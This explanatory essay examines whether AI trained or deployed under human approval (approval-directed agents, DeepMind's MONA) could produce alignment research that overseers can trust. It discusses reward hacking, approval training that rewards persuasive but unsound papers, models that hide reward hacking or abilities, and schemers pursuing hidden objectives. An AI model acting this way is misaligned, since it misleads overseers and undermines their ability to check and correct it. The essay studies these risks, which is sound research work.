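# Could AI systems limited by human approval produce trustworthy alignment research?

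## What approval-bounded AI is and why alignment research is the task proposed for it

Approval-bounded AI takes only the steps that an overseer, judging beforehand, expects to be good. The overseer can be one person, a group, or a group with AI assistants, and uses this judgement either to set rewards during training or to decide what the system may do once it is in use. One task people hope to give such a system is alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their makers and users intend, because the results could make later, stronger systems safe.

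Suppose such a system submits a paper arguing that a certain training method will keep a stronger model, not yet built, honest with its users. The paper reports experiments in which the method worked on present models and gives reasons to expect the same of the stronger one. The overseer must accept or reject the paper. Accepting a sound paper gives the developers a safer way to build their next model, but accepting an unsound one may lead them to build a model that deceives people and to believe that it is honest. An overseer who rejects everything they cannot fully check avoids that mistake but gets little out of the system. The value of the approval limit in this task therefore depends heavily on how well overseers can judge such papers, and researchers disagree about that.

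### From approval-directed agents to MONA

The idea goes back to 2014, when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. Most writing on the safety of advanced AI at the time assumed goal-directed machines, which choose actions to bring about some outcome. Christiano described an agent that instead estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after long reflection, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. His later note *Abstract approval-direction* defines this as picking the action *a* that maximises V(*a*), the extent to which the human operator would, on reflection, consider *a* a good action. An approval-directed chess player would make the moves its overseer thinks are strong, even when it could have found better ones.

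Christiano expected mistakes in the design of an approval-directed agent to do less damage than mistakes in a goal. An agent given a slightly wrong goal has a motive to hide the error, because a correction would interfere with that goal. If an overseer rates actions lazily, an approval-directed agent does mediocre work, which people are likely to notice.

A closely related idea became known as process supervision, which means rewarding a system for how it works rather than for the outcomes. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a post from the developers of the AI research assistant Elicit, argued for this kind of training and credited Christiano and Jonathan Uesato with most of whatever was new in it. Steven Byrnes uses both the older name and a newer one, MONA, in the title of his post *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*.

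MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a training method from Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cite approval-directed agents as an earlier statement of a similar aim. They added a precise objective and experiments.

The method modifies reinforcement learning, in which a developer lets a system (the agent) act, scores what it does, and adjusts it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. An agent works through an episode in steps. A step ends when the agent receives a reward, or a response from its surroundings on which it could base its next move. Ordinary reinforcement learning aims at the following:

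$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{\pi}\left( r(s_i,\pi(s_i)) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\tau}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\right]\right)$$

The state $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$. The policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, so $\pi(s_i)$ is the action it takes in that state and $r(s_i,\pi(s_i))$ is the reward for that action. The sum adds the rewards of all later steps $j$ up to the last step, $T$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\tau}$ averages over the ways the episode could continue, given the policy and how the surroundings respond to actions ($\tau$). The operator $\arg\max_{\pi}$ selects the policy that makes the whole bracket as large as possible.

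Because of the sum, training strengthens an early step whenever that step leads to high reward later, whether or not anybody understands why it helped. MONA takes the sum out:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{\pi}\left( r^{I}(s_i,\pi(s_i)) + r^{A}(s_i,\pi(s_i)) \right)$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward for the step, and $r^{A}$ is the approval reward, the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. A developer could also remove future rewards from the ordinary objective by setting $\gamma$ to 0, but training would then give the agent no reason to prepare for later steps. MONA supplies that reason through $r^{A}$. The optimisation is short-sighted ("myopic") because it covers only one step, though the overseer looks further ahead when giving approval.

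The overseer can form this forecast by asking the agent to explain why its step is a good idea, consulting a prediction market, or commissioning a research project on the likely effects. They must not let the agent carry on and then score the step by its result, because real outcomes would again shape what the agent learns. They do not need to be able to carry out the plan themselves. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be enough for the overseer to predict how useful a step is, because people find it easier to evaluate plans than to devise and execute them.

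MONA requires more than scoring each step separately. A trainer can score steps one at a time, as earlier work on process supervision did, and still pass later rewards back to earlier steps. MONA doesn't allow this, and it also rules out step scores derived from final results.

### Single-step and multi-step reward hacking

Approval-bounded AI is meant to prevent one kind of reward hacking. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues divide it into two categories by the number of steps it needs.

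In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action is enough to earn the reward. A shop assistant, for example, can make a sale just by telling a customer that an ill-fitting coat suits him. Sycophantic language models, which have learned to tell users what they want to hear, do much the same.

In multi-step reward hacking, the agent gets a high total reward by following an undesired plan with at least two necessary steps, neither of which is enough alone. For example, an employee whose manager lets him draft his own targets might set them low in January and collect a bonus for beating them in December. The low targets earn him nothing by themselves, and the same year's work would have earned no bonus against honest targets.

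Research offers similar opportunities for reward hacking. Suppose an AI first writes a test of honesty and then trains a model to pass it. In an example with invented numbers, the overseer scores a demanding test at 0.8 and an easy one at 0.6, and the trained model then earns 0.5 on the demanding test or 1.0 on the easy one. With $\gamma$ set to 1, ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two rewards, giving 1.3 for the demanding test and 1.6 for the easy one, so it favours the easy test. At the first step MONA uses only the overseer's scores, so it favours the demanding test, even if the overseer never suspected that an easy test might lead to a higher reward later. One of the three experiments by Farquhar and colleagues had this structure, with programming tests in place of honesty tests, and MONA avoided the hack that ordinary reinforcement learning produced.

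If the overseer instead fails to see how weak the easy test is and scores it at 0.9, MONA too favours the easy test. This is because the error fits into a single step, and MONA does not protect against single-step reward hacking, as Farquhar and colleagues state. They recommend combining MONA with scalable oversight, a family of methods that use AI help, such as debates between AIs or splitting a question into parts, to improve the overseer's judgement.

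They also advise designers to make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. This is hard to do in research. An AI that writes a whole paper and is rewarded for it as a whole has taken one step, however many arguments the paper contains. A developer could have the overseer approve the design of each experiment, then the analysis, then each inference. But somebody eventually has to decide whether the conclusion about the stronger model follows, and a persuasive mistake at that point is a single-step problem.

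### Safe but too weak to matter

Approval limits block good surprises along with bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that human experts understand to an area lit by a spotlight. Scalable oversight tries to widen the lit area, while MONA keeps the agent inside it. Both dangerous and excellent strategies lie outside. As an example of an excellent one, they give "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and saw only after the game that it was brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning such a move, because no overseer would have forecast its value.

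Christiano had accepted this limitation in the original proposal. He wrote that the quality of an approval-directed agent's decisions is limited by the ability of the agent or the overseer, whichever is lower. He later gave the example of an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and justifies it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or they can refuse and permanently give up many things the AI could do.

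A developer thus has to choose between a system kept within what people understand, which may be safe but too weak to matter, and a system without that limit, which can use strategies that nobody can check. Building the weaker system also does nothing to stop somebody else from building a powerful, unsafe one. Byrnes asks how much performance a developer would give up for safety by using process-based supervision, a loss called the "alignment tax." On the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, whether anyone can get smarter-than-human AI this way.

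A system limited to strategies that people understand can still exceed ordinary human performance by working faster and on many more things at once. For most purposes, it is unclear whether such a system could compete with one without this limit. Alignment research is a special case because even a moderately capable system could matter a great deal if its findings made it safe to build a more capable one.

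### Leike's minimum viable product

In March 2022, Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, published *A minimal viable product for alignment* on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. The title uses a business term for the simplest version of a product that already does its job. Leike argued that humans may be unable to solve alignment completely. They could instead build an AI system aligned well enough to speed up alignment research, use its results to align more capable systems, and in time reach a full solution if one exists.

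Leike gave several reasons why a limited system might suffice. It would have to be more capable than the AI of 2022, but it would not need to be smarter than the best human experts, because machines work faster than people and can try many things in parallel. It would not need to act in the physical world or on the open internet. It also would not need to reveal everything it knows, as long as it sometimes said something helpful. He also found it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea is promising than to come up with a good one, and he asked what the best of 100 or 1,000,000 ideas sampled from a future language model would look like. This last reason depends on someone being able to identify the best idea.

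Another motive was the shortage of researchers. In 2022, Leike thought the field had far more ideas and projects than people to pursue them, and that automation would let organisations turn computing power, and so money, into progress on alignment. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview with Filan (2023), he pictured AI taking over one type of task after another while human researchers concentrated on the rest, until machines did 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks and research output had grown by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000. If human hours limit progress and the same people spend all their time on the last 1 percent of the work, the team can in principle finish 100 times as much. By the same arithmetic, any judgement that stays with humans, including approval, soon limits how fast the rest of the work can proceed.

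Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, presents the shortage as more urgent in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He fears a period in which AI does most of the work of making AI more capable while safety still depends on "slow, scarce humans". He also uses Leike's term "alignment MVP" more strictly than Leike did, to mean an AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. He reasons that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability), and probably a good deal easier. An alignment MVP in his sense may still work under human supervision, so his definition is compatible with an approval limit.

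Leike acknowledged that a system that can do alignment research might accelerate AI progress more than alignment. Most of the daily work in empirical alignment research resembles ordinary machine-learning research, so a system that can do one can probably help with the other. He responded that developers would probably automate machine-learning research anyway.

Leike's post does not mention approval-directed agents, and either proposal could be adopted without the other. But both depend on humans being able to recognise a good alignment proposal, possibly with help from AI they trust. If humans can do this, existing techniques that train on human feedback might be enough to align the MVP.

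The plan has become common since then. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* describes automating safety research as the main plan of many AI companies. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) criticises the plan but calls it a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence. In that paper's sketch, developers first build agents that can do empirical alignment work and confirm that they are not scheming, which means strategically pursuing a hidden objective. People and agents then gather evidence about the next generation of agents. If the evidence is good enough, the new agents join the research staff and help assess their own successors. The plan relies on the gaps in capability being small enough for each generation to do the research needed to align the next. If one generation is wrongly approved, the error could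 pass to the next, because the approved agents would help assess it.

### Empirical and conceptual alignment research

How well an overseer can judge alignment research depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith's main distinction is between empirical and conceptual research, based on how people can judge the work rather than the thinking that went into it. People can judge empirical alignment research largely by experiments and tested predictions, much as they judge biology or physics. Conceptual alignment research is work that neither experiment nor formal proof can settle when people have to judge it, so they must rely on reasoning and debate, as they do in philosophy or in forecasting the distant future. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual achievement, but it does not count as conceptual research by this definition because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

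Carlsmith's examples of empirical work include the MONA paper and a 2023 study by Burns and colleagues, who tested whether supervision by a weak model can bring out the abilities of a stronger one. He also lists a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues trained a model not to show bad intentions in its written reasoning and found that this hid its reward hacking without removing it.

Carlsmith's examples of conceptual work include *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), in which Leike and several co-authors asked how to create agents that behave as the user intends and outlined a research direction. He also includes a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues to have AI systems debate each other before a human judge, and 2021 work by Christiano and colleagues on how to get a model to report what it knows. When these works appeared, readers could judge whether they were convincing,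 but no available experiment would have shown whether the proposals work on systems far more capable than the people supervising them. Researchers can now test parts of the early ideas on scalable oversight, because they have models capable enough to take part. Carlsmith's criterion is whether the test is available before the decision.

AI systems already do some empirical alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers work on ten alignment failures, with a human baseline of 28 people who each had at least a year of technical experience in AI safety and a paper on the failure in question. Results on all the tasks could be measured with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools. The paper cautions that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that its measures are only proxies for how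 a model behaves in deployment.

The paper on honesty that the overseer had to accept or reject contains both empirical and conceptual work. Other researchers can repeat its experiments on present models and would have a fair chance of finding any flaw. Its claim about the stronger model is still conceptual when the overseer has to decide, because testing it directly would require building that model. Carlsmith makes a similar point about arguments that a system is safe to use. Even when all the evidence comes from experiments, somebody has to combine it into an estimate of the risk, and he regards that work as at least partly conceptual.

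### Four positions

Researchers have taken four main positions on whether people can trust the alignment research they approve. John Wentworth, in his post *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), compares the humans to a client who hires an expert in a field the client doesn't understand, and he expects them to accept wrong work without noticing. Leike holds that good alignment research is easier to recognise than to produce, so overseers, with AI assistance where needed, can get useful results from systems that have better ideas than they do. Carlsmith would automate the testable research first and use it to improve how people evaluate the rest. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that even AI systems with no hidden objective could produce a convincing safety assessment that is catastrophically wrong, because human judgement is systematically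 flawed on some of the tasks involved.

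## The case that overseers would approve persuasive errors

Wentworth's objection is more about the people who order the research than the AI that does it. He opens *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* with a comedy sketch, "The Expert", in which a client asks for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can draw this, but the client takes him to mean that it is possible in principle. Wentworth expects developers who hand alignment research to an AI to be like this client and know very little about what they are ordering.

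### The ignorant client

A client like this may be lucky enough to hire an expert who means well, knows what the client needs, and ignores the confused instructions to do the right job. But a well-meaning expert may also guess wrongly what the client wants, or the two may wrongly believe they understand each other. A less scrupulous expert can deliver something that looks right and hide its faults, which Wentworth supposes is lucrative. Many plans for automating alignment research try to improve the expert, for example by letting several copies of a language model work on the problem together. Wentworth thinks these plans do nothing about the main bottleneck, because the client still doesn't know what to ask for or which requests make sense.

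He illustrates the misunderstanding with GPT-3, an early language model that continued whatever text it received. Someone asks the model whether people will be happy with the outcome of an action it has just proposed, and it produces the kind of text that might follow such a question on the internet. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and correctly finds that it is only predicting text and isn't trying to deceive anyone. Their boss concludes from this that they can trust the answer, even though the answer has nothing to do with whether the action is a good one.

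Developers now train their models to answer questions, so this exact mistake is less likely, and Wentworth thought that at least 30 percent of the people hoping to outsource alignment would spot it. He expected that the mistake would usually be subtler. Overseers might still reason as the boss did. They might establish that the AI behind the honesty paper has no hidden objective, and take this as a reason to believe that the paper's training method will work on a stronger model, but an AI with no hidden objective can still be wrong about whether the method will work.

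It takes some expertise to tell an expert from a charlatan, or from a confident person who knows nothing, so looking for a better expert doesn't solve the problem. Wentworth quotes the programmer and essayist Paul Graham, who wrote that people without taste can't recognise a good designer from a portfolio. Graham added that they can't go by awards and past jobs either, because those depend mostly on fashion and connections. An AI's overseers face the same difficulty when they choose which behaviour to prompt for or reward. If they can't tell expert reasoning about alignment from inexpert reasoning, their rewards will not reliably strengthen the expert kind.

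Engineers often make up for what they don't know by building something, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Wentworth argues that this fails here because clients can't fix problems they can't see. Leike, who now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, is more hopeful. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), he argues that developers can gradually improve their safeguards as they improve their models. Progress has come through many versions, which gives researchers repeated chances to find and fix failures.

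Leike's reply has some force against anyone who expects a single sudden leap in capability, but it answers Wentworth only for failures that somebody notices. If the honesty method produces a model that hides its dishonesty well, or if the method fails only in models more capable than any yet built, every round of testing gives a good result and the developers continue.

### Outputs that people can check

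*AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. He assumes that once one developer can build a system capable of destroying the world, several others will be able to do so within about two years. He concludes that a safe AI would prevent disaster only if it could perform a "pivotal act", something large enough to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. In item 30, he argues that no pivotal output exists that people could check and then safely use.

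Yudkowsky argues that because people can't perform a pivotal act today, an AI that makes one possible must know something they don't, at the very least that a certain sequence of actions leads to the result they want. Without that knowledge, they can't work out everything the sequence would do. The AI also considers options that never occur to them, and its outputs take effect in a world that nobody fully understands. He gives the example of a person in the thirteenth century who sees the full design of an air conditioner and still can't tell why cold air comes out, because the design depends on physics they don't know. He concludes that people could foresee all the effects of an AI's plan only if the AI were much weaker than they are in that field.

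This argument is most convincing for plans that act directly on the world, such as building molecular machines, which is Yudkowsky's usual example. The overseer of a research paper has the narrower job of judging whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, and people can sometimes do that for results they could never have found themselves.

Yudkowsky imagines a textbook arriving from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that turned out to work. He thinks people could then probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, so they would evidently be able to understand and apply the textbook's methods. But they would also know that those methods had worked. If an AI wrote the textbook, readers would have to judge the methods for themselves, and Yudkowsky thinks the field has no means of recognising real progress. They would also have to judge correctly the first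 time, because he expects the first serious failure with a dangerously capable system to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, returned to the question in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *If anyone builds it everyone will plausibly be fine*, a post that disputes the book, quotes them as saying that an AI able to solve the hard version of the problem would be "too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy". Overseers who can't check a piece of research might still accept it if they have good reason to trust its author, but Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they could have good reason to trust such an AI. Leike's proposal assumes that a less capable AI could do enough of the work.

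### How approval selects for persuasion

Training an AI on human approval could make its papers misleading even if the AI does not want to mislead anyone. As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI writes 100 alignment papers, 20 of which are sound. Overseers approve 90 percent of the sound papers and 30 percent of the unsound ones. The developer then trains the AI on these decisions. The AI gets no better at research, but it learns to write unsound papers that overseers approve 60 percent of the time.

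| Out of 100 papers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound papers approved | 18 | 18 |
| Unsound papers approved | 24 | 48 |
| All papers approved | 42 | 66 |
| Sound share of approved papers | 43% | 27% |

The developer sees approvals rise from 42 to 66 percent and could easily take this for progress. Meanwhile an approved paper has become less likely to be sound. If $q$ is the share of all papers that are sound, $s$ the rate at which overseers approve sound papers and $u$ the rate at which they approve unsound ones, then

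$$\text{sound share of approved papers} = \frac{q\,s}{q\,s + (1-q)\,u}$$

Overseers can count their approvals, but they can't measure $u$ without an independent way to tell which papers are unsound. Even a small $u$ matters a great deal when most papers are unsound. For 90 percent of the approved papers to be sound in this example, overseers would have to approve only 2.5 percent of the unsound ones.

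Real training could improve the research as well as its presentation. If overseers approve 60 percent of unsound papers, the AI would have to raise the share of its papers that are sound from 20 percent to about 33 percent to keep the sound share of approved papers at 43 percent. Whether training would do this depends on whether it is easier to learn to do better research or to hide the flaws in bad research.

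In item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that human raters make regular, predictable errors. A system that learns exactly what they reward will learn those errors too, which is a reason to expect that an AI would learn to exploit its overseers' mistakes. If overseers approved unsound papers purely at random, the AI would have nothing to learn from those mistakes. MONA doesn't prevent an AI from learning predictable errors when the whole paper counts as one step.

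A commenter on *If anyone builds it everyone will plausibly be fine* recalls a case from early work on training with human feedback. A simulated hand learned to create the illusion of holding a ball, because this was easier than holding it and the human graders couldn't tell the difference. The commenter suggests imagining the same thing with arguments about whether an alignment plan will work. A second camera angle could have exposed the hand's trick, but overseers have no comparable way to check claims about a model that doesn't exist yet.

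Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, describes a similar experience in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025). When he gave language models a technical problem, they returned proofs that looked plausible at first but assumed the conclusion at one of the steps. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a while. Proofs from OpenAI's o1 looked even more convincing, and he took longer to find the holes. He concluded that when a model can't be both convincing and correct, it tends to be convincing.

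These are one researcher's impressions, without counts, of models that newer ones have since surpassed, but they suggest how a more capable model can be harder to check even as its work improves. A colleague predicted that Demski would soon need a team of mathematicians to find the model's errors. Demski disagreed, because he could ask the model for a version of the proof that a computer can check, and count it as a failure if the model couldn't supply one. Nobody can check most of the reasoning in the honesty paper this way.

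Demski's worry about the future follows a scenario from a later post by Wentworth. A company's alignment team asks an early but useful AI how to align superintelligence, and the AI produces work that looks fine at first glance. The team has experience only with present-day systems and can't test the answer without building the superintelligence they fear. They decide the problem is solved and let the AI keep improving itself.

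One commenter objected that an AI this sloppy should be just as bad at self-improvement, since its ideas for making itself more capable would also sound good but fail. Demski replied that developers can quickly test such ideas for their immediate effects and discard the ones that don't work. These tests miss ideas that work at first and cause harm later. He had watched a developer call an AI programming tool magic after a few simple examples, then lose most of that enthusiasm over the next few hours. Demski expects future tools to seem good for much longer, so people may not discover their flaws for months or years.

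### Whether human-made research would fail too

If overseers can't tell good alignment research from bad, research by humans has the same problem. Companies would accept persuasive errors from their own staff, and a person who had solved alignment would struggle to convince anyone. A later review of Wentworth's post makes the second point. The reviewer thinks that checking ideas is generally easier than producing them, and that a world where this was mostly false would be peculiar, because marketplaces of ideas wouldn't work at all. A commenter on Demski's essay adds that people can be misled about alignment without AI, and thinks the AI researcher Yann LeCun already believes, wrongly, that he has solved it. If this reply is right, both plans fail, so the sceptics have given no reason to prefer human researchers.

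The reply doesn't count against Yudkowsky's view, because he already thinks that human alignment research is failing, partly because the field can't recognise progress. It would be a good answer to Wentworth if overseers were equally good at judging papers by people and by AI, but they probably aren't, partly because they usually know more about a colleague's motives than about an AI's.

If a colleague had written the honesty paper, the overseers would know roughly what that person wanted from it. They might suspect the colleague of exaggerating to get a promotion, but they would have little reason to fear that the colleague secretly wanted the next model to deceive people. They could also ask which doubts the paper left out, and they would know from years of working together how far to believe the answer. If an AI had written it, the overseers would first have to find out the AI's objectives,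 which is one of the questions alignment research is meant to answer. The AI's reassurances would also be weak evidence, because training may have rewarded it for sounding reassuring.

Reviewers who know a colleague's motives can still miss that colleague's honest mistakes. Human researchers have awkward incentives too, and Yudkowsky complains that almost everyone in the field chooses problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. But unlike the AI, a human colleague has not gone through thousands of rounds of training on what these particular overseers will approve. Bowkis and colleagues expect this kind of optimisation to concentrate an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They also expect AI errors to look unlike the human mistakes that reviewers are used to finding.

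In an invented example, the same overseers might approve 30 percent of unsound papers by colleagues and 60 percent of those by a trained AI. Both error rates are bad, but a developer relying on the approved papers would be worse off with the AI's.

Human researchers may not be able to do all the work themselves. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026), AI companies have effectively admitted that they will have to hand safety work to AI once systems can improve themselves. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, describes their fear that humanity would otherwise get "left in the dust". If the companies are right, it becomes important to make overseers better judges before the handover.

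### Overseers with more expertise

Wentworth first considers whether better interfaces could help. He tells the story of a plane, possibly the B-52 bomber, that had identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear side by side. Pilots kept retracting the wheels by accident when landing, until somebody put a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever. An AI's interface could similarly remind users that the AI's words may not match reality. But the interface's designer has to know which mistakes users are likely to make, which requires expertise in alignment or help from someone who has it. An interface also can't do much for a user who would have to learn several intermediate ideas before understanding the answer.

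His preferred remedy is for the client to become an expert too. He doesn't expect anyone to become a full expert in alignment soon, but he thinks partial knowledge usually helps in proportion. In the GPT-3 example, a boss who had thought about failures other than deception would have been more likely to notice that the answer was meaningless, though the chance of missing the error would still have been uncomfortably high. Likewise, if study lowered the overseers' approval rate for unsound papers from 60 to 40 percent, the sound share of approved papers would rise from 27 to 36 percent, which is a real improvement but still leaves most approved papers unsound.

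Wentworth thinks that anyone who hopes to have AI align systems much smarter than people needs to understand the problems of aligning such systems. He thinks experience with methods that most people expect to fail on smarter AI is of little use for this. He wants overseers to work on the difficult parts of the problem themselves, so that they know what to ask and which failures to look for. They will have no smarter-than-human systems to practise on, and he expects their understanding to remain limited. He still considers improving it more valuable than further improving the AI, because he sees the overseers' understanding as the main bottleneck.

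The reviewer of Wentworth's post also considers training the AI to explain its answers as usefully as possible to its audience. This might reduce misunderstandings, but overseers who know little about alignment would have trouble telling whether the skill carried over from the training examples to alignment research. A reckless company might also follow a reckless plan that its AI suggested. The reviewer thinks a much more cautious developer could get some value from outsourcing by moving one step at a time and reflecting on each proposal at length. It would also need strong safeguards against deception by an AI more capable than its overseers, and the reviewer says nobody yet knows how to build them.

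## The case that judging research is easier than producing it

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike argues that evaluating work is usually much easier than doing it. His examples are smartphone buyers, who judge a product they could not have made, and sports spectators, who can see who is playing well without being able to play well themselves. If alignment research is like this, overseers can recognise a good honesty method without being able to invent one, and the problem facing Wentworth's ignorant client is less serious than it seems.

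Leike allows that there are exceptions, and the AI researcher Jason Wei gives several in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, and following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing new code. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for people in general. A scoreboard quickly shows who won a game, and buyers can quickly tell whether they like a product. The honesty paper's main claim is about a model that nobody has built yet, so checking it is more like testing the diet.

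### Christiano's case for early help

Christiano applies the argument directly to research in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to *AGI Ruin*. He calls Yudkowsky's claim that people couldn't check an AI's contributions "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because he thinks practical experience in research and development shows that checking is far easier than producing in virtually every field. He gives no examples, and he states most of the disagreements in the post without argument. He also says this point is not central to his own hopes for alignment.

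Yudkowsky expects an AI that could do valuable alignment research to be catastrophically dangerous already. Christiano expects AI to start helping in small ways much earlier, by generating ideas, noticing problems with them and suggesting changes. He thinks that by the time AI systems can double the pace of AI research, they can also greatly speed up alignment research. He expects AI to get gradually better at improving itself through ordinary research and development, so he sees no reason why runaway self-improvement should come before useful work on alignment.

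Christiano doubts that an AI would hide its abilities until it was strong enough to act against people, because developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, and this training selects against any system that holds back. He expects developers to have an AI that does something slightly less impressive before they have one that can design molecular machines. If he is right, overseers can begin with modest papers from systems not much more capable than themselves, and learn from their mistakes while those mistakes still do little harm.

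He also rejects the idea that one output has to save the world. Aligned AI could reduce the danger through many contributions, such as better alignment methods or convincing demonstrations of the risk. An overseer who turned down a good paper because it was too hard to check would then lose only that contribution.

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people must align the first critically dangerous system correctly on the first try, but he says they can learn from experiments before then. For instance, researchers can already build small models of alignment failures, and he thinks they can study in advance how an AI might behave well in order to deceive its programmers. But he concedes that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so failures won't force them to solve it in time. He expects people to depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning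 for some of the highest-level questions. Whether the honesty method will work on a much stronger model is plausibly one of those questions, and the ordinary experience of research and development is least reassuring there.

The timing could also fail. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that progress might be gradual and predictable until a system can do research by itself, and then jump to superintelligence unless somebody interrupts it. Developers would have to stop at a system that is useful but not yet much more competent than people, and stay there long enough to use its work.

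### Three claims about checking

"Evaluation is easier than generation" can mean that checking a proof is easier than finding it, that confirming a flaw is easier than discovering it, or that ruling out every flaw is easier than producing flawless work. The evidence for these claims differs a great deal.

Computer science supports the claim about proofs. Leike cites the widespread belief that P is not equal to NP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. In symbols, a set of problem instances $L$ is in NP if there is a fast checking procedure $V$ such that

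$$x \in L \iff \text{there is a } w \text{ with } |w| \le p(|x|) \text{ and } V(x,w)=1$$

Here $x$ is the instance, $w$ is the proof, and the polynomial $p$ keeps the proof reasonably short. For example, finding out whether 8,633 has a divisor between 2 and 100 takes some searching, but if somebody proposes 89, a single division confirms it. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly without being given a proof. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

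By definition, solutions to NP problems can be checked quickly, so the theory doesn't show that alignment research can be checked quickly. In the discussion under his post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth argues that most practical problems are outside NP. He imagines an AI giving him a mathematical proof that a certain fridge is best for him by his own long-term values. He couldn't verify it, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof makes the right assumptions about them. Similarly, a computer could confirm every step of a proof about honesty, but the overseers would still have to decide whether its definition of honesty matches what they mean by the word.

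A flaw can be easy to confirm even without a formal proof. Overseers might read the honesty paper for a week without noticing that a tenth of its test questions also appeared in the training data. Once somebody tells them which questions, they can compare the two files and be sure within an hour. Similarly, a security expert may take months to find a weakness in a program, but can then prove it exists by breaking in. Because confirming a flaw can be so much easier than finding it, AI critics might help overseers who would never find the flaws alone. This is the main reason to hope that they can.

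Some alleged flaws are hard to judge even after someone explains them. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* cites a debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano over whether AI would overtake people suddenly or gradually. In 2021 many people who followed it couldn't tell who was right. AI research will probably be similar, according to the post, with reasonable points on every side and no way for readers to know which are correct. The post concludes that grading research might be only slightly easier than producing it.

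Ruling out every flaw is much harder than confirming one, because the overseer has to consider every way the work could be wrong. It can even be harder than producing the work. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program stops. One commenter on Wentworth's post observes that people who produce something can keep to methods they understand, while people who check it have to deal with whatever they receive.

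Overseers can respond by refusing anything they can't follow. Another commenter describes a good code reviewer as someone who asks for an explanation or a simpler version when the code is too hard to understand. This helps when the reviewer is confused, but the greater danger is code the reviewer has confidently misread, because then the reviewer has no reason to ask.

Suppose a paper has five serious flaws and a review has an independent 90 percent chance of finding each one. The review is almost certain to find at least one, so an overseer who rejects papers with any known flaw will reject this one. But if the AI repairs the flaws that reviewers find and resubmits the paper, the chance that all five are gone is only $0.9^5$, or about 59 percent. More rounds of review help if the reviewers missed the remaining flaws by chance, but not if these reviewers are unable to detect them.

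### How reliable the judgement has to be

If overseers use an AI for ideas that people then test, being able to confirm flaws is often enough, because a bad idea that gets past them wastes an experiment. But if they are going to build a stronger model because of the honesty paper, they need to rule out, with high confidence, any flaw that would make the model deceptive. Checking could be 100 times easier than research and still be too hard for the overseers to do reliably.

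When Leike discussed his 2022 proposal with other researchers, he thought it unlikely that people on their own would reject every bad alignment proposal. He was optimistic about a weaker claim, that people with AI assistance can evaluate alignment proposals better than they can produce them.

He also pointed out that overseers can reject many good proposals, because a developer can use more computing power to generate others. In the example from the previous section, only 43 percent of the approved papers were sound. Suppose much stricter overseers approve 10 percent of the sound papers instead of 90, and 0.5 percent of the unsound ones instead of 30. Out of 1,000 papers, of which 200 are sound, they approve 20 sound ones and 4 unsound ones, so 83 percent of the approved papers are sound. Discarding nine tenths of the sound papers would be far less practical for a human research group than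 for an AI that writes papers cheaply.

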